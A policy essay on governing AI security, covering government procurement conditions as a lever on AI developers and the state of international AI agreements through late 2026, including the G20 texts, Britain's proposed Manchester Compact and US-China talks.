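In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to test the most advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to withhold government contracts from companies that fail, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The test concerns AI security in the sense of preventing harm done with AI. The contracts would give developers a financial reason to pass, and the government could inform other buyers by publishing the results.

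### When a company accepts, splits its product or walks away

Whether a purchasing requirement changes a company's behavior depends on four amounts. G is the company's profit from government sales before it pays for the new requirement. C is the cost of meeting the requirement for the government. S is the additional cost of keeping a separate government version, and E is the additional cost of extending the practice to every customer. The company will choose the cheaper of S and E, so it accepts the contract if

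G > C + min(S, E)

If it accepts and E is below S, other customers also get the practice, which is spillover. The figures below are invented and could stand for millions of dollars over the life of a contract.

| G | C | S | E | C + min(S, E) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 18 | Accepts, keeps a profit of 12, and extends the practice to everyone |
| 30 | 10 | 12 | 25 | 22 | Accepts, keeps a profit of 8, and maintains two versions |
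| 15 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 18 | Walks away, because accepting would lose it 3 |

In the last row E is below S, as in the first, but there is no spillover because the company never takes the contract.

E is a net cost, so it falls by any extra amount that other customers will pay for the better product. If private buyers in the last row would pay 5 more for a certified product, E falls from 8 to 3. The company then accepts, because the profit of 15 exceeds the cost of 13. A credible certificate can therefore make a purchasing rule work even when the government's spending is too small to persuade the company on its own.

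A supplier that already runs a separate system for government has a low S. If S is 3 and the other figures are those in the first row, the supplier accepts at a cost of 13 and gives the improvement only to the government. So the biggest government contractors may be the easiest to sign up and the least likely to change what everyone else gets.

A stricter rule can also protect fewer people. Suppose it raises both C and E to 14 while S stays at 12. The company still accepts, because 30 exceeds 26, but it now maintains two versions. A government that cares mainly about the wider market might do better with a milder condition.

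Buyers can improve their chances by acting together. Two states that each offer the company a profit of 15 cannot separately persuade it to accept a cost of 18. If their terms are identical, they offer 30 together, and the company may have to pay the 18 only once. States already pool purchases by having one state negotiate a contract that others adopt. But as the Federation warns, this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms, including any bad ones.

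The example leaves out rivals and cheating. If a careful company turns down the contract, a less careful one may take it. And if nobody checks, a company can easily accept the terms, sign an attestation and spend almost nothing, which leaves the government and the company's other customers no safer.

### Contracts in place of law

Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School who specializes in government procurement, calls this way of making policy "regulation by contract". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that agreements between the government and individual companies lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes, and bind only the parties who sign them. Officials can settle a contract within days without publishing the full text, and the two parties can amend it later.

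Enforcement also comes late, because under ordinary federal contracts a supplier that believes the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Some defense agreements fall outside the main procurement rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, which makes the profit G in the worked example less certain than it looks.

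Tillipman was writing about limits on what the military may do with AI, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over such limits. Newman's proposal is mostly about the reverse, using government contracts to influence suppliers. Tillipman later acknowledged that contracts, though "weak at constraining what the government does with these tools", are highly effective at influencing the companies that supply them.

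Tillipman's own examples also weaken the objections about durability and reach. FedRAMP, the US program for approving the security of cloud services, began as guidance from the budget office. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into statute. Contract conditions can also reach companies that never signed the contract, because a contractor responsible for its whole product will pass the government's terms on to the developer whose model it uses, even if no flow-down term requires it to. These conditions still don't reach a company that sells to neither the government nor its contractors.

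The objection about deliberation is harder to answer, and it matters more as purchasing becomes more effective. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered". An agency could start by scoring participants' bids higher and later refuse to consider bids from anyone else, without a vote in Congress. A company that lost a contract this way might be able to challenge the scoring, but not necessarily the benchmark behind it.

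Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret, because developers would otherwise tailor their models to them, but proposes that CAISI publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors, with the classified details in a separate annex. That would preserve the influence of purchasing while letting companies, Congress and courts see what the standard is.

Supporters reply that purchasing should supplement law. Tomei and colleagues present it as one method alongside regulation and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. The Federation argues on more practical grounds that states are signing AI contracts now and legislation is difficult, so the contract is the first place where a state can protect itself.

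A legislature can also write the purchasing rule itself. Congress did this in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and Tillipman calls this the cleanest route. A statute provides the debate and permanence that informal contract terms lack, but it gives up most of their speed, so supporters cannot claim both that speed and a statute's legitimacy for the same rule. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues want to add references to AI risks to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but that could also be slow, since the Federation of American Scientists says the regulation may take years to update.

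It is also uncertain whether contract terms will lead to laws, as they did with FedRAMP. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, complains that "procurement" has become the popular answer when Congress will not pass legislation. If legislators come to see contracts as sufficient, they will have less reason to pass laws.

### Whether a buyer can act as a regulator

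Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can set AI standards, even if everyone accepts their right to try. *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) examines Britain's policy of leaving responsible use of AI in the public sector largely to the officials who buy it. He calls this policy a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible answer that the government gives confidently but gets wrong, and disputes two assumptions behind it.

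Setting standards through purchasing assumes that the buyer has authority over both the company and the public body that will use the system, but a purchasing office normally works for that body. If a welfare department wants software to detect overpayments, its purchasing officials are there to obtain it. Orla Lynskey, in a review for the law journal Jotwell, explains that officials would have to police the department they serve, which procurement law does not equip them to do. Lynskey's example of the risk is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly told welfare recipients to pay back benefits. Procurement law also applies mainly before a contract begins, while the department and the supplier can go on changing how they use the system for years.

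When a government sets AI standards through purchasing, the supplier may end up deciding what they mean, even though the government is assumed to write the rules. A buyer that wants a "fair" or "safe" system has to define the word as requirements that a supplier can build to and an official can check. Without detailed public guidance, the buyer relies on industry standards or the supplier's own interpretation, and the supplier may then assess its own compliance. Lynskey describes this shift in the power to decide, from the buyer to the company, as "regulatory tunnelling".

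In a University of Bristol policy briefing, *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, Sanchez-Graells adds that public buyers lack digital skills and increase the risk when they rely heavily on outside consultants. Procurement rules also limit how precisely buyers can prescribe a technology, and buyers must consider alternative solutions, often without an agreed way to compare them. In a blog post, *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, Sanchez-Graells read a report by British regulators as evidence that most buyers cannot critically assess AI suppliers or discipline them. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, argues that procurement's traditional focus on price, competition and innovation does not cover the transparency and oversight that AI needs.

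The shortage of skills affects AI security in both senses, but the conflict of interest is stronger over how a government uses AI than over protection from attack. A welfare department and its purchasing office both want the system protected from attack, but the department has reason to resist a condition that restricts how it may use the system on citizens. A government could therefore judge a supplier's defenses tolerably well and still judge its own conduct poorly.

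Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would certify industry standards before public buyers use them, and develop its own standards where no suitable ones exist. It would also license AI systems before public bodies deploy them. The briefing advises governments against using procurement as a tool of digital industrial policy, which conflicts with Newman's wish to set standards "while promoting AI development and use". Officials find it harder to reject an industry's products when they also have to help that industry grow.

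Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis, since they also found that agencies lacked expertise and depended on vendors. They would help agencies do the job better instead of taking it away from them, through shared certification modeled on FedRAMP, independent audits during the purchasing process, and published assessments of each system's effects. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to review riskier purchases more closely, as San José and Colorado do, and to require suppliers to complete a standard fact sheet.

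A central testing team largely meets the objection about skills, because one group of experts can serve hundreds of offices. It resolves the conflict of interest only if the team does not report to the officials who want the system. Sanchez-Graells's authority would meet that condition, and purchasing contracts could still require suppliers to follow its standards. But a government would first have to create, fund and staff the authority, and officials would keep signing contracts in the meantime.

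### What civil-liberties groups and suppliers fear

GSA's draft AI terms for federal contracts, published in March 2026, drew complaints from groups with very different interests. In a joint letter, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026) accused the Trump administration of using federal purchasing to press AI companies to comply with its political goals. They objected that the terms required AI systems to be politically neutral without defining neutrality in a measurable way, which would confuse companies and give partisan officials another weapon. They expected the terms to remove safeguards and deter responsible companies from working with the government.

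The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) had published the case for the "power of the purse" two years earlier. The positions are compatible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote that governments should withhold money from "shady contractors with inadequate security systems". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), submitted with other civil-rights organizations, aims to "strengthen and expand" the rules. These groups want conditions on public money, provided they are clear and serve the public.

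But the next administration can use the same power to set different conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that even a plain term like "lawful" depends on how the administration in power interprets the law. The group wanted safety tests as a condition of government contracts, and those tests could be reinterpreted in the same way. Governments can also work against each other. California's order directs the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions that label companies supply chain risks. If the officer finds a label improper, state agencies get guidance on how to keep buying from the company.

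Suppliers complain mostly about cost and control. *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* (2026), by the technology trade association NetChoice, predicts that the draft would push leading AI providers out of the federal market by making them follow a separate set of rules for government. In the terms of the worked example, NetChoice argues that C and S are too high for G. A contractor that builds on another company's model would also have to vouch for systems it cannot inspect, and suppliers would have to obey future guidance whose cost they could not estimate when they signed. BSA (2026), a software industry group, said that the terms would make it harder for agencies to adopt low-cost commercial AI. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Palantir, also submitted comments. MeriTalk reported that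 technology groups feared the draft would deter vendors.

Trade associations have an interest in predicting that their members will leave. Tillipman observes that government contractors rarely do and usually fight over the terms instead. However, AI developers may be in a stronger position than most contractors. Tillipman (2026) notes in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of the leading companies' commercial revenue.

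The burden also falls more heavily on smaller companies, which often lack the government divisions that large companies use to absorb new terms or negotiate around them. Tomei and colleagues, who favor purchasing standards, concede that the cost of compliance can keep firms out of the market and reduce competition. With fewer suppliers to choose from, the government could be less able to insist on its standards.

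Tillipman says a buyer governs its purchase when it insists on testing, limits the use of its data and keeps the ability to switch suppliers, but controls the company when it dictates how the company builds and runs its product. Newman's recommendation fits poorly with this distinction, because many security best practices concern how a company builds and runs its product. A requirement to guard model weights, for example, affects how the developer runs its own offices and data centers. Supporters could answer that the buyer cannot get a secure product any other way.

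Tillipman thinks the strongest defense of firm, uniform terms is that most agencies lack the capacity to negotiate good terms of their own. Tillipman would build that capacity and keep the default terms narrower. This is sound advice for a government with time and money to hire, but the four civil-liberties groups wrote in their joint letter that the federal capacity to buy and deploy AI responsibly was at an all-time low. Until that improves, agencies may have to choose between firm, uniform terms that fit some purchases poorly and weaker terms they negotiate themselves.

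The GSA draft offers some support for the view that contract terms can receive public scrutiny. GSA released it through a routine update to its standing contracts, without traditional rulemaking, and at first accepted comments only until March 20, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). After GSA revised the text, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) said in August that the agency had "substantially improved" the draft, although EPIC still opposed the neutrality requirements. Public comment can therefore improve a contract term, but the agency largely decides how much time critics get. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* makes a similar point about California, where companies cannot lobby a legislative committee to soften the certifications. People who distrust corporate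 lobbying may welcome that, but consumer and civil-rights groups also lose the chance to be heard there.

### Facts that would decide the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about who ought to make rules, which can't be settled by measurement. The rest depends largely on how companies, officials and legislators behave.

Researchers could estimate how often E is lower than S for security practices by comparing what companies sold to private customers before and after a purchasing rule took effect, and checking whether similar companies outside government work made the same change anyway. If suppliers mostly keep two versions, purchasing requirements will not establish best practice for the industry. It would also help to know which suppliers stop selling to governments when terms become stricter. Departures by a few small firms would support Tillipman's concern about unequal burdens, while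 departures by leading developers would mean that governments had overestimated how much their business was worth to suppliers.

Sanchez-Graells's argument depends on whether officials can tell a supplier that complies from one that has only signed a form saying it does. An independent laboratory could test a sample of products whose makers had all signed for the same requirement. If many failed, that would show that the contracts did little to regulate suppliers. Governments could also publish how often a reviewer stopped a purchase that a department wanted. If a reviewer never stopped one, the suppliers may have been excellent, or the reviewer may have had no real power to refuse.

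Testing Tillipman's warning about contracts replacing law requires a longer record, one that shows how many purchasing requirements survive a change of administration and whether legislatures that adopt them pass broader laws sooner or later than those that don't. FedRAMP, a cloud security program, has survived changes of administration, but few people outside the industry felt strongly about it, so it may be a poor guide to what Congress will do about AI.

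## Has international agreement become harder since 2019?

In February 2019 Newman predicted that coordination on AI would get harder the longer governments waited, and they have now waited almost eight years. AI diplomacy since then is the most direct evidence on this prediction, but it is a single case in which delay, more capable models and changes of government coincided. Earlier technologies offer some comparison.

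### Four earlier technologies

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The authority would have run the mines and plants, inspected every country and punished violators without a Security Council veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was still building its first bomb, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. The two sides never agreed on the order, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Governments could hardly have started talks earlier, but the American monopoly and the Soviet bomb program already gave each side something to protect.

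In 1899, before anyone had flown a powered airplane, delegates at the Hague peace conference agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. Their armies gave up little, since nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon. William Crozier, an American delegate, wanted the ban to expire because accurate bombing might one day shorten wars. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more useful, and Germany, France and Russia did not join. Both sides bombed from the air in the First World War.

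The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came ten years after the first satellite, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large space programs. It bans nuclear weapons from orbit and bars countries from claiming the Moon. The superpowers had little use for bombs in orbit because ground-launched missiles were cheaper and more accurate. The treaty allows spy satellites and missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, both of which the superpowers valued. When the Soviet Union tested a weapon that would travel only part of an orbit before coming down, American officials concluded that the treaty did not forbid it. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since.

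Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, had been on the market for more than half a century when governments limited them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers had plants, customers and a record of fighting regulation. But chemists had warned of the damage since 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 while it worked on substitutes. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their consumption by about the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as others joined. Amendments later turned the cut into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

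### How the choice of cases changes the lesson

Someone arguing for speed can correctly point out that the Outer Space Treaty came before any country had put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and contrast it with the nuclear arms race on the ground. Someone arguing for patience can correctly point out that the Montreal Protocol came late and worked, while the balloon declaration came early and collapsed.

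Governments sign agreements most readily when they give up little, and they usually give up least when a technology is new. Early agreements may therefore look easy to reach, but they may fail as soon as the technology becomes valuable, as the balloon declaration did. A list of famous treaties also undercounts the cases where waiting led to no agreement, because if governments put off a subject and never negotiated, there is no conference for historians to study.

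Whether an agreement counts as early also depends on the starting point. The Outer Space Treaty was late if measured from Sputnik, but early if measured from the first bomb in orbit, since no one has ever put one there. A fair test would list every technology of a given kind, including those on which nobody proposed limits, and, before looking at the outcomes, record what each government had at stake. Four cases can show that an early proposal may fail and a late one may succeed, but not how often either happens.

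In these four cases, what governments stood to lose explains the outcome better than the date does. Delay mattered when it gave governments more to lose, as it did with aircraft between 1899 and 1907. DuPont, the main producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, had less to lose by the time of the Montreal Protocol because it expected to sell substitutes. AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies make the most capable products, but those companies have no harmless substitute that would earn them as much.

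### What governments have signed on AI

Most AI agreements since 2019 have asked governments to endorse principles, support research or keep talking.

| Date | Step | What governments took on | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | To promote broad principles, including security and robustness, with no penalty for ignoring them | The US adopted them; China endorsed a version at the G20 a month later |
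| November 2023 | Joint guidelines for secure AI development | No duties: security agencies from 18 countries advised developers | An American agency led the work with a British one; China took no part |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | To identify shared risks, support research and meet again | Both signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | To link national AI safety institutes and work out when a model's risks become severe | The US signed; China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
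| February 2025 | Paris summit | To pursue inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; the US refused |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | To cooperate voluntarily on aims such as secure and trustworthy AI | Both endorsed the declaration |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | To discuss AI governance, drawing on a scientific panel's report | China favors a UN role; the US rejects international control |

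Outside this sequence, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but exempts national security, so it does little for AI security in either sense.

The joint guidelines of 2023 come closest to what Newman wanted on the protection of AI systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote them with partner agencies. The guidelines cover four stages in a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They advise developers to work out how an attacker might target a system, check the software and data they get from others, protect model weights and watch how the system behaves in use.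 The agencies finished the guidelines in the same month that leaders at Bletchley could agree only to study the wider dangers. But the agencies were adapting security practice they already knew, and most of their countries were allies who had long shared intelligence on cyberattacks. The guidelines therefore show that friendly governments can agree on technical advice quickly, but not whether rivals can.

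The 28 countries that signed at Bletchley included rivals, and they and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At Seoul six months later, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their safety institutes, and a larger group of ministers promised to work on risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. This promise was more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley, but China did not sign it.

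At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. The United States thought the text went in the wrong direction, and Vice President JD Vance warned there against stifling the technology with regulation. The British government thought the text was too thin, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. Counting signatures would make both refusals look like votes against cooperation.

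In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they had launched in November 2024, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name suits governments that dislike talk of safety, but it also describes the joint testing the members had been doing, so the change is better evidence about politics than about whether technical cooperation had weakened.

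The United Nations General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarizes a private discussion of the meeting. Several participants called the outcome a glass half full, and more than one thought Geneva was the first real chance for governments in poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The panel has a three-year remit, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A government that mainly wants access to AI may sign a safety text to get it and then put little effort into safety.

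The United States and China have been recruiting partners separately. According to Brookings, Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. A country can cooperate with both groups, but it would have to reconcile the contacts, funding and procedures it gets from each.

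### What the G20 ministers agreed in September 2026

The G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, works by consensus and cannot force its members to do anything. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and hosted a two-day ministerial meeting in North Carolina at the start of September. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the United States wanted members not to set up new institutions for governing AI. Canada had signaled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust. China's embassy had not said whether China would attend.

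On September 2 the ministers agreed on the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026). It identifies them only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill," so the text alone does not show which governments support it. The ministers asked each country to make its own policy and to "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, but they left room for international discussions and did not reject new international bodies outright. This gives the United States most of what it asked for, though a country that wants to keep negotiating can still cite the language on international discussions.

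The G20 ministers wrote about standards mainly in terms of trade. They want standards to give investors certainty, help products work together and avoid unnecessary obstacles to commerce. They also expect AI to help officials compare different countries' standards, which could reduce duplicate testing. If that worked, it would slightly weaken the lock-in argument, because governments could keep different rules and still recognize where their requirements match. But governments would still have to settle any real differences themselves, such as how well a developer should guard its model weights. The ministers also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Although consumers can judge whether a chatbot is useful, they have almost no way of telling whether a thief could steal its weights.

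In the passages on the public sector, the ministers support government buying more strongly than setting conditions for it. They aim to find and pilot valuable uses of AI in public services, measure the results and expand what works. They list "innovation-friendly procurement practices" among the requirements for successful adoption, along with secure infrastructure, good data and skilled staff. They also promise practical measures to develop and procure AI, and cooperation across borders "where applicable".

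The ministers endorsed a second text at the same meeting, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which organizes its advice by stage, from research to adoption. It recommends using public procurement to "create early markets for emerging technologies" and attract private investment. It favors voluntary, industry-led standards early in development and, later, standards that specify results and let companies choose how to reach them. Under the principles, new regulation should fill gaps that existing law cannot cover, regulators should consider the harm of delaying a useful technology, and cooperation between countries should be voluntary.

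Newman wanted governments to use their spending to set standards while promoting AI. The ministers addressed promotion in detail but left standard-setting mostly to industry. Both texts use the word "secure" many times without defining it, and neither contains a common test, a duty to report incidents or a security condition that buyers should impose. A government could still impose such a condition, since "subject to applicable conditions" and "secure" are broad enough to allow it. Stan argues that G20 language matters even without legal force, because governments cite it when they act at home. If so, officials will be able to cite these texts in support of either stricter or looser purchasing rules.

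### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the leaders' summit in Miami, which opens on December 14, 2026. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of the House of Commons on November 30 that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British year. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

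- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out that other governments have not agreed to any of this. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, Britain's first task will be to get consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. The article also describes disagreements within the British government and a very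 tight timetable.

Burnham based the appeal partly on a letter from the institute, which he read to the committee (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham added that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection or a greater willingness to report may explain some of that rise, but a jump of that size in one month would be hard to explain by those factors alone.

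Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before it writes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is close to the order Newman recommended, but British protections against dangerous models may have to wait for governments that are in no hurry. Members of Parliament have been pressing for stronger oversight at home. Ministers are moving ahead on ordinary cyber defense with a separate bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would also cover data centers.

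The Compact needs American and Chinese support because either country can block a G20 consensus, and companies in the two countries build most of the leading models. Britain could instead gather a smaller group of willing countries, as the headline in Enikos suggests. Those countries could agree on how to test and buy AI, but they could not inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission.

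Burnham has tried to phrase the plan in terms Washington can accept. In September he offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its relations with the European Union, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In November he credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump and said it helped if everyone was "talking the same language". While pushing for global rules that Trump rejects, Britain is also working on an AI defense partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Washington's main objection in North Carolina was to a new international institution, which the Compact's four elements don't require. National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the checking.

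Some of the elements are more difficult than others. Reporting incidents is probably the easiest, because companies would provide information after something has gone wrong. Human control is easy to endorse in general but hard to define in a test. Independent checking is more intrusive. Burnham suggested that experts might work inside the laboratories, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome foreign experts there. Even domestic checking has limits. Liam Byrne, one of the members questioning Burnham, observed that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company.

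The fourth element could be especially awkward for China. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone download and modify them. A strict version of this guardrail would restrict that practice, but a vague one would require little of anyone.

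### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments met at the highest level three times between May and November 2026. Trump visited China from May 13 to 15. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) judged that the visit had made the two countries' discussions of AI more pragmatic, though a leading Chinese university would be expected to view a state visit favorably.

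In September President Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The incident channel is a modest commitment, but it is useful because if an AI agent built in one country attacks a bank in the other, officials can call someone before they decide whether a government was behind it.

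Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. They differed publicly on AI, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in an interview, which AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major" military actions and operations. The second promise is narrower, because it could leave AI to make the many smaller decisions an army faces. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

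Either version is broader than the November 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons, but less certain, because it rests so far on one American official's account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on managing AI safety, but also that Trump said the two had not discussed a definition of superintelligence, without which it would be difficult to limit.

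Competition continued the same week. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a friendly meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On that view, Chinese models are themselves a security threat, and a rule that slowed both countries equally would give up that defense.

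Chinese official language on AI risk has been more favorable to international rules. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a framework that lists the possibility that AI could one day seek power and escape human control. Xi has since called for cooperation on safety, and China is building its own international organization. These positions may be sincere, but they also serve China's interests. A country that trails in advanced chips loses less from common limits than the leader does, much as the Soviet Union lost nothing in 1946 by proposing that the United States destroy its bombs first.

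### Harder positions, or governments readier to agree?

Most of the evidence that positions have hardened comes from multilateral meetings. The United States signed the summit statements at Bletchley and Seoul, refused to sign the one at Paris, and by September 2026 was asking the G20 not to build institutions. The G20 ministers put national sovereignty near the top of their text. Two groups of countries are forming around the United States and China, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power more than they did in 2019.

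But several governments now discuss dangers that the strategies Newman surveyed barely mentioned. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel and, according to Bessent, on human involvement in major military action. Britain wants independent checks on developers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Their plan would probably benefit their own companies, and a US-led coalition is unlikely to bring about agreement with China. Still, governments can regulate companies more easily when the companies ask for rules instead of fighting them.

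Growing AI capability can make agreement both easier and harder, because it raises the damage an agreement might prevent and the advantage a government gives up by signing. Suppose an agreement would spare a government 10 units of expected damage but require it to give up 15 units of advantage. The government would refuse. If better AI raises the damage to 40 and the advantage to 30, it would sign. If the damage rises to 40 but the advantage rises to 60, it would have a stronger reason to refuse than before. Greater capability alone therefore does not determine whether agreement becomes easier or harder, and the result may differ by subject.

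The American objections do not depend on existing American rules. Kratsios objects to who would make the rules, and Bessent to losing a lead. If lock-in were the cause, governments would object mainly to the burden of changing rules they already have. The European Union has reason to make that objection, since its AI Act is in force. The main US order on advanced models, signed in June 2026, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as Brookings notes, so the United States would have no licensing system to dismantle under a treaty.

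Lock-in also poorly explains the largest break in the record. Switching costs build up gradually, but American policy changed within weeks of a new president taking office in January 2025. Delay may still have mattered, because governments that wanted stronger commitments had a more willing partner in Washington in 2023 and 2024 but did not get them. Those commitments might not have survived, however, since a president who refuses to sign a voluntary declaration can also ignore one that a predecessor signed.

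Looking only at the Trump administration's record excludes the effect of a change of president. The administration refused the Paris text in 2025, endorsed a nonbinding one in New Delhi a year later, and then made two limited arrangements with China, while continuing to reject global regulation. It seems to have become more willing to deal with specific dangers, especially in private with its most important rival, but no more willing to accept international rules. This record does not fit the simple version of Newman's prediction, that every kind of coordination gets harder. A narrower version fits better, because broad rules that include both Washington and Beijing look harder to reach than they did in 2023, while arrangements about incidents look easier.

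The clearest way to separate the two readings would be to ask the same governments for the same commitment more than once. Most summit texts differ so much that a government may refuse one year and sign the next because of the wording. Britain could keep one element fixed throughout its presidency, such as a duty to report serious incidents within a set number of days, and record who accepts it and who objects. If governments moved toward accepting it after a serious incident, with the same leaders in office, that would be evidence that experience makes them readier to agree. If they asked for longer deadlines and more exemptions as their own companies grew, that would be evidence that rising stakes harden positions.

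Burnham promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, after warnings from people who knew the technology. The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, came in late November, so it cannot have caused the British proposal, though it may have sharpened his tone. To test whether such incidents matter, it would be better to compare countries that suffered a serious AI incident with similar countries that did not, and check whether their positions diverged afterward.

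Governments' use of the incident channel will be more informative than their statements about it. A government risks nothing by reporting a foreign company's failure. Reporting that a domestic company's agent has broken into systems abroad is embarrassing and could expose the company to lawsuits, so a government that did it promptly would be showing that it is willing to cooperate. Much of this communication will stay secret, but officials could publish how many reports each side made and how quickly the other replied.

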